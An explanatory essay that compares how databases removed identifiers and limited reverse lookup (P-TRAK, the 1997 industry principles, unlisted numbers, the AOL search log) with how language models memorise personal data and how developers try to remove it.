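# Removing identifiers from databases as a precedent for personal data in language models

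## How a database and a language model each hold facts about a person

A database of people arranges facts about individuals so that users can find a given fact quickly. Telephone directories are the most familiar kind, and credit bureaus, marketing firms and people-search websites keep others. The compilers of these databases have long protected the people in them in four ways. They leave out unique identifiers such as Social Security numbers, which the US government issues for tax and benefits. They also leave out people who ask not to appear, prevent users from looking up a name by number, and remove entries on request.

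A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also holds facts about people, because developers train it on enormous quantities of text and much of that text names somebody. Developers can search and edit the training text much as a directory's publisher edits a file, but the trained model has no entry for a person that they could leave out or delete.

### A directory of three people

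Suppose a small telephone company keeps this file of subscribers:

| Key | Name | Street | Telephone | Social Security number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth Abney | 14 Mill Lane | 555-0142 | 000-41-7730 |
| 2 | Carl Dorsey | 3 Station Road | 555-0178 | 000-52-1194 |
| 3 | Joan Pruitt | 27 Mill Lane | 555-0116 | 000-38-6025 |

Each row is a record, holding the company's information on one subscriber. Each column is a field, and a value's column determines its meaning, so every value in the fourth column is a telephone number. The key is a value that no two records share, so a program can use it to pick out one record. An index is a separate list, sorted by one field, with a pointer from each value to its record. With an index on names, a program can go straight from "Dorsey" to record 2 without reading the other records.

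Before the company publishes a directory from this file, it can drop a field. If it removes the last column, all three people stay listed with their streets and telephone numbers. It can also leave out a row. If Dorsey asks for an unlisted number before the directory goes to press, the published version contains only the other two records.

Reverse lookup is a search that starts from a number, address or other detail and returns the person. Searching by number requires an index on the telephone field or a program that reads every row. If the company leaves out that index and refuses such searches, people can still use Abney's name to find her number, but they can't get her name from the company with only the number. Alphabetical order happens to make reverse lookup impractical in a printed directory, since a reader might have to go through a whole city's listings to find a number. Pruitt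 can also ask to be removed, and the company then deletes record 3 and the index entries that point to it.

Dorsey and Pruitt have each made an opt-out request, asking to be left out of or removed from a collection that would otherwise include them. The company handled Pruitt's request by deletion, which removes the stored data so that no query to the directory can return it. Refusing reverse lookups is suppression, which keeps the data but stops the service from showing it. The file still links 555-0142 to Abney, and the service could show that link again if the policy changed.

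Pruitt's deleted record will reappear if the company rebuilds its directory every year from a supplier's file that still includes her. Compilers therefore keep a suppression list of people who have opted out and check new data against it, which requires keeping enough information about Pruitt to recognise her. Copies that have already been released are harder to remove. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its 2023 guidance on de-identifying government datasets that recalling a data release is "difficult if not impossible".

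The protection gained by dropping a field depends on the field. A Social Security number or a private telephone number is a direct identifier, a value that picks out one person by itself. A quasi-identifier picks out one person only in combination with other details. Birth date, postcode and sex, for example, are often enough together. In the file above, "Mill Lane" narrows the possibilities to two people, and a birth date would probably settle which. According to NIST, publishers removed names and Social Security numbers from many data releases in the 1990s, but researchers re-identified people from the details that remained.

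European law uses a wider category. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) quotes the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The EU's Court of Justice has read this to cover opinions as well as facts, and information that is neither sensitive nor private. Whether somebody is identifiable depends on all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them. The Council of the European Union repeats this test in a text on the Digital Omnibus, a pending reform of EU digital law. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. Under this definition, every cell in the company's file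 is personal data. The sentence "the treasurer from Mill Lane was late with the accounts again" very likely is too, although it contains no direct identifier and would fit in none of the columns.

### From a web page to a set of weights

Language models learn from sentences like that. In this example, the same three people also appear on the web. Dorsey advertises as a plumber, a local newspaper quotes Pruitt on a planning dispute, and Abney is treasurer of a swimming club whose contact page includes the line "For membership fees call the treasurer, Ruth Abney, on 555-0142."

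A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the club's page, and a developer adds it to a training corpus, the text from which a language model learns. The corpus has no telephone column, so software has to recognise Abney's number by its format in the middle of a sentence. But the corpus is a set of files, and anyone with access who knows the number can search for it and delete the line. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that a developer can treat a training dataset like a database, although nobody can treat the model that way.

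Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The telephone number might become four tokens: "555", a hyphen, "01" and "42".

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with incoming tokens. Given "call the treasurer, Ruth Abney, on", the procedure yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The training program looks up the token that really came next, "555", and computes a penalty called the loss:

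loss = −ln(probability given to the true next token)

If "555" had a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and shifts the weight a very small distance that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

It does the same for the hyphen, "01", "42", and the rest of the corpus, usually processing many passages at a time.

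Training on the club's page once typically changes the probabilities only a little. If a dozen other sites have copied the page, training repeats that change a dozen times, while other text changes the same weights in other directions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces this in Pythia, a family of openly available models, where other training data constantly erode the model's memory of passages it can recite, so those passages depend on heavy duplication in the corpus.

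After training, each of the model's weights is its starting value plus the sum of all the shifts it received, from Abney's page and from recipes, court reports and football results. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is "not a table of canned completions". One can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up a text file on a disk. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that this is generally impossible for a model, and that even the people who build models typically do not know where a given piece of information is stored.

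Logging the shifts that Abney's page caused in the weights and subtracting them afterwards would not exactly undo its influence. Each shift depended on the weights at that moment, which depended on every earlier page, so without her page all the later shifts would have been slightly different. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the sure way to keep her page from influencing the weights is to train again without it. Bogen and colleagues say this is often prohibitively expensive.

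The model may still output the number. When a user types a prompt, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, and a separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

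Suppose a user asks the model for Abney's number. A model that has learnt nothing about her will still have learnt what local telephone numbers look like. If it gives "555" and the hyphen a probability of 1, and every pair of digits after them an equal chance, it produces 555-0142 once in 10,000 tries (1/100 × 1/100). If training has instead made each of the four correct tokens 95 per cent likely, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, and greedy decoding gives the right number every time. Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a probability distribution so sharply peaked that one sequence dominates.

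People disagree about what to call the way a language model holds facts. Lemley and Cooper accept the word "stores", as long as it isn't taken to mean that a model works like a database. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) specify in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that a model can memorise its training data without holding a copy of it. Regulators disagree about the same question in legal terms.

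### When text counts as memorised

A model has memorised a piece of its training text if it has learnt to reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for near matches that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original and accepts a match below some threshold. This is sensible for prose, where a changed comma hardly matters, but less so for telephone numbers, because one wrong digit can make the number someone else's.

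Since nobody can read the number off the weights, researchers look for it with prompts, and the choice of prompt gives two different definitions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set them out:

- A training text is *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the corpus can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.
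- It is *discoverably memorised* if the model produces it when prompted with the words that truly preceded it in the corpus. If a training passage consists of a beginning *p* and a continuation *x*, then *x* is discoverably memorised when the prompt *p* yields *x*.

To test whether Ruth Abney's number is discoverable, the developer prompts the model with "For membership fees call the treasurer, Ruth Abney, on" and checks whether 555-0142 follows. The number is extractable if a stranger who has never seen the club's page can get it with a prompt such as "Ruth Abney telephone number".

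The true preceding words are about the best cue a tester could use, and Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorisation as an upper bound on what a model has memorised. Extractable memorisation is closer to the harm, because a person who already has the club's page does not need the model to find Abney's number. It is also much harder to rule out, because no tester can try every prompt. If a tester fails to extract the number, that is weak evidence that nobody else will.

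Because a model's output is sampled, a single failure to produce a fact is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't hold it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that the text a model generates depends on how the program picks each token. Xiong and colleagues report a definition that accounts for this by using the probability that the text appears at least once in *n* attempts. If Abney's number has a 2 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

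Personal details also tend to be too short for the usual test of extraction. Nasr and colleagues counted an extraction only when at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data, a length they chose so that no match could be an accident. A telephone number is only a few tokens long. Borkar and colleagues, who study e-mail addresses, count an address as extracted if it is in the training data and also appears in the model's output for some prompt. This rule suits short items better, but if applied to telephone numbers, it would occasionally count a lucky guess.

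### Corpus, weights and surrounding system

A developer who wants to keep a model from outputting Abney's number can change the training corpus, the weights, or the software around the model.

The developer can delete the club's page from the corpus or mask the number with a placeholder such as "[telephone]". This is the closest equivalent to dropping a field from a database or never entering a row. It helps only with models not yet trained, and only where a person or program has recognised the text as worth removing. Bogen and colleagues note that even after a developer has removed every training text containing a telephone number, a model may still generate that number from what it has learnt about others.

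Once a model has been trained, the developer can retrain it from scratch on the edited corpus or attempt unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its corpus. Bogen and colleagues write that most unlearning methods for generative models target the output, making unwanted text less likely without guaranteeing that the model could never produce it. Changing a model's weights can therefore suppress information without deleting it.

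A chatbot is a model wrapped in other software, which assembles the prompt, adds instructions and may include an output filter that blocks or alters an answer before the user sees it. A filter that looks for 555-0142 would catch those digits whether the model had memorised them or produced them by chance. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is suppression, and the operator has to keep some record of Abney's number to hide it, much as the telephone company kept Pruitt on a list. It also works only when users go through the operator's software. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without the filter.

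The surrounding software may also contain ordinary databases. Lin separates the information that training leaves in the weights from the text in the current prompt, and both from external stores, such as logs, user profiles and document collections, that the product uses to fill the prompt. A chatbot with web search can answer a question about Abney by fetching the swimming club's page, even if its weights contain nothing about her. In that case, retraining the model would not help her. The club would have to take her number off the page, or the search service would have to drop the page from its index.

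## Social Security numbers taken out of P-TRAK in 1996, and the industry rules of 1997

The telephone company in the example protected its subscribers by dropping a column before it published the directory. In June 1996 Lexis-Nexis, an American company that sold online access to a large library of legal documents and periodicals, similarly took Social Security numbers out of P-TRAK, a file that its customers were already using.

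P-TRAK was a database for locating people. Lawyers used it to find witnesses, heirs and debtors. Scientific American, in *Personal Information Goes Public*, put its size at 300 million names. When P-TRAK opened, subscribers could see a person's name and aliases, current and earlier addresses, month and year of birth, and Social Security number.

Lexis-Nexis bought these records from Trans Union, one of three national credit bureaus, which keep files on how people borrow and repay. Each file begins with identifying details called the credit header, typically a person's name, aliases, birth date, Social Security number, current and earlier addresses, and telephone number. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricted who could see the rest of the file and for what purposes, but it did not cover the header, so the bureaus could sell it freely. Chick (1996), a law librarian, noted that P-TRAK sometimes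 included unlisted telephone numbers, which people might have given to lenders.

The first complaints came from Lexis-Nexis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described "a deluge of telephone calls from subscribers" in its December 1997 report to Congress. Law librarians also argued about the product on their mailing list. Lexis-Nexis stopped displaying Social Security numbers on 11 June, eleven days after launch, according to a company statement that Diamondstone (1996) reposted online as *Statement on the P-TRAK file from LEXIS-NEXIS*.

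### Users could still search by number

Lexis-Nexis had stopped displaying Social Security numbers but still let subscribers search by them. A subscriber who already had a number could enter it and get the matching name and address. Chick and Scientific American both reported this in 1996, and the FTC cited testimony that it was still true in June 1997. To answer such searches, the system must have kept the numbers, or something computed from them, in an index, so Lexis-Nexis had suppressed the numbers without deleting them.

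Trans Union sold separate products for searching by Social Security number and for finding one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described them in *Individual Reference Services Group, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2001). "Trace" took a Social Security number and returned a name and address, while "Retrace" took a name and address and returned the Social Security number and telephone number. After 11 June, P-TRAK users could still enter a Social Security number to find a name and address, as with Trace, but could no longer get the number itself, as with Retrace.

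Searching by Social Security number had a legitimate use, because many people share a name and many move house. One non-profit agency that traced parents who owed child support claimed it found 90 per cent of them when it had a Social Security number and 57 per cent when it did not.

The FTC also saw that a thief willing to spend the time and money could enter invented nine-digit numbers into a service of this kind until one matched someone worth impersonating. There are a billion nine-digit strings, so if each of P-TRAK's 300 million names had its own number, about three guesses in ten would have found somebody. The thief would then have had a matching name and number, the pair that Lexis-Nexis had stopped showing. Lexis-Nexis said it checked the background of every subscriber, which made this less likely on P-TRAK than on a service open to anyone with a credit card.

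### The e-mail alarm of September 1996

Most of the public heard of P-TRAK only in September, after someone posted a message about it to RISKS, an internet discussion group on the dangers of computing. The original message was fairly accurate, according to Chick, but people added to it as they passed it on. One version claimed that anyone with a credit card could get a person's Social Security number, birth date and mother's maiden name.

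Much of this was wrong. P-TRAK had stopped displaying Social Security numbers three months earlier, and only Lexis-Nexis subscribers could use it. It had no field for a mother's maiden name, although it showed a listed person's own maiden name, which may be how the mistake began. It also held no credit histories, though some readers of the message came to believe it did.

Some of the corrections were also misleading. Blank (1996), in *Message prompts responses on SSN privacy*, wrote in a University of Michigan newspaper that the e-mail "incorrectly suggests that P-TRAK contains Social Security numbers", although subscribers could still use those numbers to find people. Lexis-Nexis described the contents as readily available from telephone directories and government records. A spokesman had said much the same, and the company later had to correct him because the data came from a credit bureau.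 A second anonymous e-mail then warned that the first was a trick to make people phone in and give their Social Security numbers.

Angry callers jammed Lexis-Nexis's customer service lines for two days. The company had set up a toll-free number for people who wanted to be removed from P-TRAK, but so many called that it switched to taking requests by post, fax, e-mail or a web form. It asked people for their full name and address. It also kept a suppression list, which Chick calls a "deletion file", and checked Trans Union's data against it at every reload.

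The opt-out covered only P-TRAK. Lexis-Nexis offered none for P-FIND, another of its files for locating people, and Trans Union continued to sell the same headers to other companies. Chick thought it would make more sense to remove people at the source, but Trans Union's telephone menu offered only removal from marketing lists. Someone who wanted to stop the sale of her address had to find and contact each seller separately, and the opt-outs of later data brokers have the same problem.

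### What the 1997 principles covered

In October 1996, three US senators asked the FTC to study services like P-TRAK. The industry responded by forming the Individual Reference Services Group to write its own rules, and the group issued its *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* in December 1997. Fourteen companies signed, including Lexis-Nexis and all three national credit bureaus. The FTC assessed the principles in its report the same month.

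How a member could use a fact depended on where it came from. Public record information came from government records open to inspection, such as court files and property registers. Publicly available information came from sources such as telephone directories and newspapers. Members could use both without restriction unless a law forbade it. The rules limited only the use of non-public information, which was private in nature and available from neither kind of source. For example, a home address in a credit header counted as non-public unless the telephone book also listed it.

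Members could sell non-public information in full only to "qualified subscribers", after reviewing who the buyers were and what they wanted it for. Police forces and private investigators might qualify. Lawyers, banks and other professional users could get a reduced version, and the general public could get even less.

| Rule for non-public information | Qualified subscribers | Professional and commercial users | General public |
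|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | Full | Partly masked | Withheld |
| Date of birth | Full | Month and year | Withheld |
| Mother's maiden name | Available | Withheld | Withheld |
| Search by Social Security number | Not restricted | Not restricted | Barred |
| Right to opt out | None | None | Yes |

Partial masking protects a number only if it hides enough digits. One seller, CDB Infotek, hid the last two, according to *Consumer Privacy Workshop-Data Base Study*, comments that Givens (1997) sent the FTC on behalf of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. A customer who could also search by number might try all 100 possibilities, which would cost at most $150 at the lowest price the FTC found, $1.50 a search. The Individual Reference Services Group's *Industry Principles — Commentary* (1997) gives the trade's agreed practice as masking at least the last four digits,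 so that nobody could reconstruct the original. Masking four digits leaves 10,000 possibilities, and trying them all at the same price would cost $15,000.

The principles banned searches by Social Security number, which P-TRAK had still allowed, but only for the general public. P-TRAK's customers were law firms, companies and government bodies, which would normally have fallen into the other two groups. The principles did not require Lexis-Nexis to switch off that search for them, or to offer the opt-out it already offered.

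The rules for unlisted telephone numbers and addresses also depended on the source. Members could not knowingly give the public an unlisted address that came from a telephone company, but they could if the same address came from another source, such as the gas company. The wording was less clear about unlisted numbers. At one point the FTC read the ban as covering numbers from any source except public records, whereas the group's commentary mentions only information from telephone companies. The principles did not cover searches for a name by telephone number, which most online telephone directories already refused, though they were outside the group.

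The opt-out applied only to non-public information distributed to the general public. The FTC noted that someone who opted out would disappear from a public look-up service built on credit headers, but the same address might still appear in a service built on motor-vehicle records. Lawyers and investigators would still see the header. The argument for such a narrow opt-out was that the people most eager to leave these databases would include many whom the police, creditors and child-support agencies most wanted to find.

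### The objections and the replies

Some of Lexis-Nexis's rivals were still selling the Social Security numbers it had hidden. The company pointed this out in its own defence, and Givens used it to criticise the whole trade, which she said included hundreds of companies with the same or similar data. Some rivals had followed Lexis-Nexis, including Information America, which removed the numbers without announcing it soon after the story reached the newspapers. Others, including Trans Union with Retrace, continued to supply them.

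The group's best answer was to let members provide non-public information only to other look-up services that followed its principles. Since the three bureaus were the only primary suppliers of credit headers, the FTC expected the rule to affect companies that had never signed the principles. The rule was stronger than the P-TRAK opt-out because it restricted the data as it entered the market.

The group's commentary states that its ban on giving out Social Security numbers did not cover numbers found in public records. Those records often contained the same identifiers, and in 1994, 22 states used the Social Security number as the driver's licence number. The FTC criticised this gap and also objected that people had no right to see what a service had compiled about them from public records. The group replied that searching so many databases for each request would be a heavy burden, that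 people could check the originals at the government office, and that electronic transfer had made copying errors rarer. It promised to look at the question again in 18 months. Its reply dealt poorly with one of the FTC's worries, that a service might attach a stranger's record to the wrong person. Checking the original at the courthouse would not reveal that mistake, because the original would be correct.

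Givens doubted that voluntary rules would work. She pointed to the Mail Preference Service, a list that the direct marketing trade had run since 1971 for people who did not want advertising by post. Many mailers ignored it, and people who signed up told her group's hotline that they saw little or no difference. She thought the draft principles, like the service, lacked sanctions. The final version required a yearly outside review with a public summary, and the FTC said it could take a company to court for deception if it signed the principles and then broke them.

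The two sides also disagreed about whether the services had harmed anyone. The group said nobody had yet traced an identity fraud to one of the services, and Givens knew of no specific case either. The FTC thought this proved little, because most services kept no record of who had looked up whom, so investigators could not trace a theft back to a search. The principles required members to keep a record of their professional customers and the terms those customers had agreed to, but not of the people those customers looked up.

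Press groups worried that regulation would go too far. A bill before Congress in 1997 would have limited look-up services to names, addresses and telephone numbers printed in the local directory. Jane Kirtley, director of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, objected that limits on truthful information passing between private persons would be a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the First Amendment forbids (reported in the committee's *FTC looks into regulating database 'look-up' services*, 1997). Journalists routinely used these services to check people's identities. Because the industry's code was voluntary, it largely avoided the constitutional question. It also left reporters free to use public records, but this left open the gap that the FTC had criticised.

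### The end of the group and its rules

Two years later Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires financial institutions to tell customers before sharing their non-public personal information with outside companies and, with exceptions, to let them opt out. Federal agencies applied the Act to credit headers. The Individual Reference Services Group and Trans Union sued to stop them and lost in April 2001, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Trans Union was a financial institution under the Act. An appeals court upheld the result in July 2002. According to the FTC, the appeals court also rejected Trans Union's First Amendment argument and found that the company's trade in consumer data "warrants reduced constitutional protection". That weakens Kirtley's objection as it applies to a credit bureau's sales, though the court was not ruling on a newspaper.

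The group closed in September 2001. Its lawyer said there was no sense in keeping a voluntary scheme now that the Act regulated the same information. The World Privacy Forum, in *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation, calls the Act "a fig leaf" and argues that it did not cover the group's members, and that they had lost interest once the threat of regulation passed. The April ruling contradicts the claim about coverage, at least for Trans Union. The forum's criticism of the yearly reviews is better supported, because the group never put them on its website and outsiders could not judge whether they had been thorough.

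Companies still sell credit headers. In late 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed treating identifying details such as a name or Social Security number as a consumer report, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB withdraws proposals on data brokers, digital payment mechanisms* (2025). That would have brought headers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025). American Banker noted in *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* that many companies rely on header data to verify identities and prevent fraud.

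### Why the number was easy to remove

Lexis-Nexis could clear Social Security numbers from its screens in eleven days partly because they were stored in their own field, so nobody had to search for them in running text. Information in an unexpected place was harder to remove. Chick found that several P-TRAK records listed a bankruptcy trustee under "previous address", which revealed that the person had once gone bankrupt, although the company had promised that the file held no financial data. Because there was no bankruptcy field to delete, the company had to trace the error back to its source.

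P-TRAK also had a single operator, Lexis-Nexis, and subscribers searched it on the company's computers, so one change there applied to all of them. Lotus Marketplace, an earlier product with marketing and credit information about consumers, would have been sold on CD-ROM, and a later opt-out could not have removed anyone from the copies buyers already had. It never went on sale, and a privacy advocate told the FTC this was because 30,000 people had complained.

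Finally, hiding the number left the rest of the record usable. A lawyer looking for a witness mainly wants an address, which P-TRAK still showed, and a lawyer who already had the witness's Social Security number could still search by it. Lexis-Nexis lost little by making the change, which may help explain why it acted so fast. If subscribers had objected to the addresses instead, the company could hardly have hidden them and kept the service open.

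## Unlisted telephone numbers and limits on reverse lookup

People consult a telephone directory to find telephone numbers, so it can't drop them as P-TRAK dropped Social Security numbers. American telephone companies instead let individual subscribers opt out of being listed. Usually, the companies left "unlisted" numbers out of the printed book but still gave them to callers through directory assistance, and kept "unpublished" numbers out of both. Many people used the two words interchangeably.

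Many households asked for unlisted numbers. In *Testimony to the Subcommittee on Government Information, Justice, and Agriculture*, Noam (1990) cited New York Telephone Company figures that 34 per cent of its residential customers in Manhattan, and 24 per cent across the state, had unpublished numbers at their own request. In California the share appeared to have reached 55 per cent. Noam, then a New York utilities commissioner, was answering the claim that only a small elite cared about privacy. He added that most police officers, doctors and judges had unlisted numbers.

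Subscribers generally paid to keep their numbers unlisted. In *Numbers and Addresses*, a post to an internet privacy digest, Glass (1993) quotes another reader who called unlisted and unpublished numbers "extra cost" features and suggested a free alternative, having the company print a name without a street address. Glass replied that neither precaution would stop a marketer who already had the number. The fee kept only the telephone company from disclosing the subscriber's details. Matching firms collected names, addresses and telephone numbers from magazine subscriptions and shops' customer files, and credit bureaus could legally supply a name and address to anyone who gave them a number. Most matching firms claimed to identify a substantial share of unlisted numbers.

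### Why a reverse directory exposes more

A directory sorted by name and one sorted by number can contain the same entries, but the searcher needs to know different things beforehand. Someone who looks up Ruth Abney by name already knows who she is and learns her number. With the directory sorted by number, a person who finds 555-0142 on a scrap of paper can learn her name and where she lives. Abney might give her number to a stranger selling a bicycle because she assumes it reveals nothing else about her.

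The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the European Union's data protection authorities, wrote in *Opinion 5/2000 on The Use of Public Directories* (2000) that with a reverse directory, a telephone number could lead to as much information as a business card. An itemised telephone bill, which lists only the numbers called, would become a list of the names and addresses of everyone the customer had rung. Some products could also search by address and return every household in a street, and a user could combine the results with city maps and photographs of the houses.

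The authorities concluded that reverse search was a new purpose, incompatible with the one for which people had agreed to appear in the telephone directory, and that it was lawful only if those people gave informed consent beforehand. They did not want to ban it outright because it could be useful. The Austrian, Danish and Portuguese representatives recorded that reverse searches had caused no particular problems in their countries.

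The Working Party also asked publishers to limit the results per page and to make it hard to copy the whole database. Anyone with a full copy can sort it by number in a few seconds, so a publisher's refusal to offer reverse lookup protects people only while the publisher controls the data.

Switchboard, an early web directory, shows how little such a refusal could achieve. Graves (1996) wrote in *Re: Switchboard*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, that the site took its entries from a commercial CD-ROM. Buyers of the disc could search by address and compile large mailing lists, which Switchboard's visitors could not easily do. Graves also guessed that tens of thousands of the numbers had changed or become unlisted since the publisher made the disc.

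By May 1998, AT&T's web directory, AnyWho, offered free reverse search. It returned the name and address for a telephone number, and listed everybody in a given street or postcode area. Tweney (1998), in *Don't lose any sleep over online privacy*, pointed out that the same information had been available for years to anyone with the patience to look it up. AnyWho let people remove their entries, and it covered only numbers in the telephone book, so an unlisted number still gave some protection against it.

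ZabaSearch, a free people-search website, removed much of that protection. Visitors could enter a name and see someone's birth year, addresses over about ten years, and telephone numbers, "unlisted or not", as the law professor Ramasastry (2005) wrote in *Can We Stop Zabasearch — and Similar Personal Information Search Engines?* The company said it drew on government records and commercial sources. A subscriber who had paid to keep a number out of the book might have written it on a credit card application or a prize draw form, and the firm that collected the form could sell it. To be removed from ZabaSearch, people had to e-mail the company for instructions and then apply in writing.

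Ramasastry thought that American courts would probably strike down a ban on such sites. In one Washington State case, a court held that the First Amendment protected a website listing police officers' home addresses and telephone numbers. The court did forbid the site from listing their Social Security numbers, reasoning that someone who has one can use it to obtain and alter other information. It treated telephone numbers as ordinary information, although a reverse directory lets people use them to find other records too.

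### Article 12 of the ePrivacy Directive

European law gives subscribers more control. Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002), known as the ePrivacy Directive, covers printed and electronic public directories of subscribers. Member states must ensure that subscribers learn what a directory is for and what its search functions can do before they appear in it. Subscribers can then decide whether to appear and with which details, and can correct or withdraw their data later. Staying out must be free of charge.

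Under the article's third paragraph, member states "may require" additional consent for any purpose other than finding a person's contact details from their name and, where necessary, a minimum of other identifiers. This is weaker than the Working Party's position because a government can choose not to require that consent. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, come closer to what the authorities wanted. Under them, subscribers should be told about uses such as reverse search, and a company needs renewed consent to use the data for an additional purpose.

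Article 12 therefore allows separate consent for searches by name and searches by number. Abney could agree to be listed under "A" and, in a country that has taken up the option, refuse to be found by a search for 555-0142.

### The AOL search log

Reverse lookup can also start from ordinary details, even after a publisher has removed every name and number it knows about. In the summer of 2006 AOL, an American internet company, published a log of its users' searches for researchers. The log contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced each account's identity with a number. Each line gave that number, the query, the time and, if the user had clicked on a result, the result's rank and website.

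AOL gave all the queries from one account the same number so that researchers could study how a person's searches developed. This also let readers piece together details of that person's life. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, a New York Times article, followed one user who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Many people could have made any one of those searches, but together they led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

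The log could also have misled a reader into thinking Arnold was ill. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, but she told Barbaro and Zeller that she researched medical conditions for her friends.

AOL apologised, and in a statement reproduced in TechCrunch's *AOL: "This was a screw up"* (2006) maintained that it had supplied no personally identifiable data with the records, though queries "can sometimes include such information". The World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* mentions Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, names and addresses among the things people had typed. AOL had cleaned the account column but left direct identifiers in the free-text column.

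The company took the files down around 7 August, about a week after posting them. By then other people had copied them, and on about 9 August strangers launched websites that let anyone search the log by keyword, user number or website visited. These sites worked as a reverse index. A visitor could enter a town or a surname, find the number of a user who had typed it, and read all of that user's other searches.

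### Birth date, postcode and sex

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had already measured how well ordinary details identify people in tables. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites her best-known result, that birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postcode) are enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population.

Linkage of this kind needs two files. One might be hospital records that omit names but include birth date, postcode and sex, and the other an electoral roll that includes names and the same three details. Where a combination of these details occurs only once in each file, a program can attach the voter's name to the hospital record. The match is reliable only if the roll covers nearly everybody, since otherwise the patient could be an unregistered neighbour with the same details.

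A rough calculation shows why three details go so far. Suppose 8,000 people under 80 live in one postcode area. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If every combination were equally likely, the chance that none of the other 7,999 residents shared a given person's would be:

(1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.87

The result is close to Sweeney's figure partly by luck, because real postcode areas vary in size and ages are unevenly spread. The hospital could make patients harder to identify by giving only the year of birth, which leaves 160 combinations, each shared by 50 residents on average.

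A publisher can blur a column in this way once it knows that the column is dangerous, but the danger is harder to spot in other kinds of data. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier studies that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website, and singled out 95 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset using four places and times for each person. AOL had no single column to blur because the identifying details in its log were scattered through sentences and differed from user to user.

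### The reversal curse

The order of words in a language model's training text can also make reverse lookup harder, even though the model has no index for its developer to leave out. Training on "call the treasurer, Ruth Abney, on 555-0142" makes the model more likely to produce the number after the name. It doesn't directly make the name more likely after the number, because the number comes last in this sentence.

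In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on a fact in one order also learn it in the other. They invented facts about imaginary celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained existing models further on them. One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. They paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing the order. They also included a third set with every fact in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

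The largest model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, learned facts only in the order it had seen. After training on description-first sentences, it gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. After training on name-first sentences, it gave the right description for a name in half of the tests, but never the right name for a description. In that last case, even the probability it assigned to the correct name was no higher than for a random name from the training set. Changing the model's size, the training settings and the amount of data did not help.

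The researchers then asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded for 79 per cent of them. When they gave it the names of those parents and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Web pages probably mention the celebrity before the parent more often than the reverse, but Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data to check. Because OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, they also tested models without such training and found the same imbalance.

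*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the curse persists even with trillions of words of training text. A few facts appear very often, but most appear rarely and may never appear in the opposite order. If that is right, the curse protects Abney more than it protects a film star. But a single popular website that lists telephone numbers before names would add the missing order to the training text.

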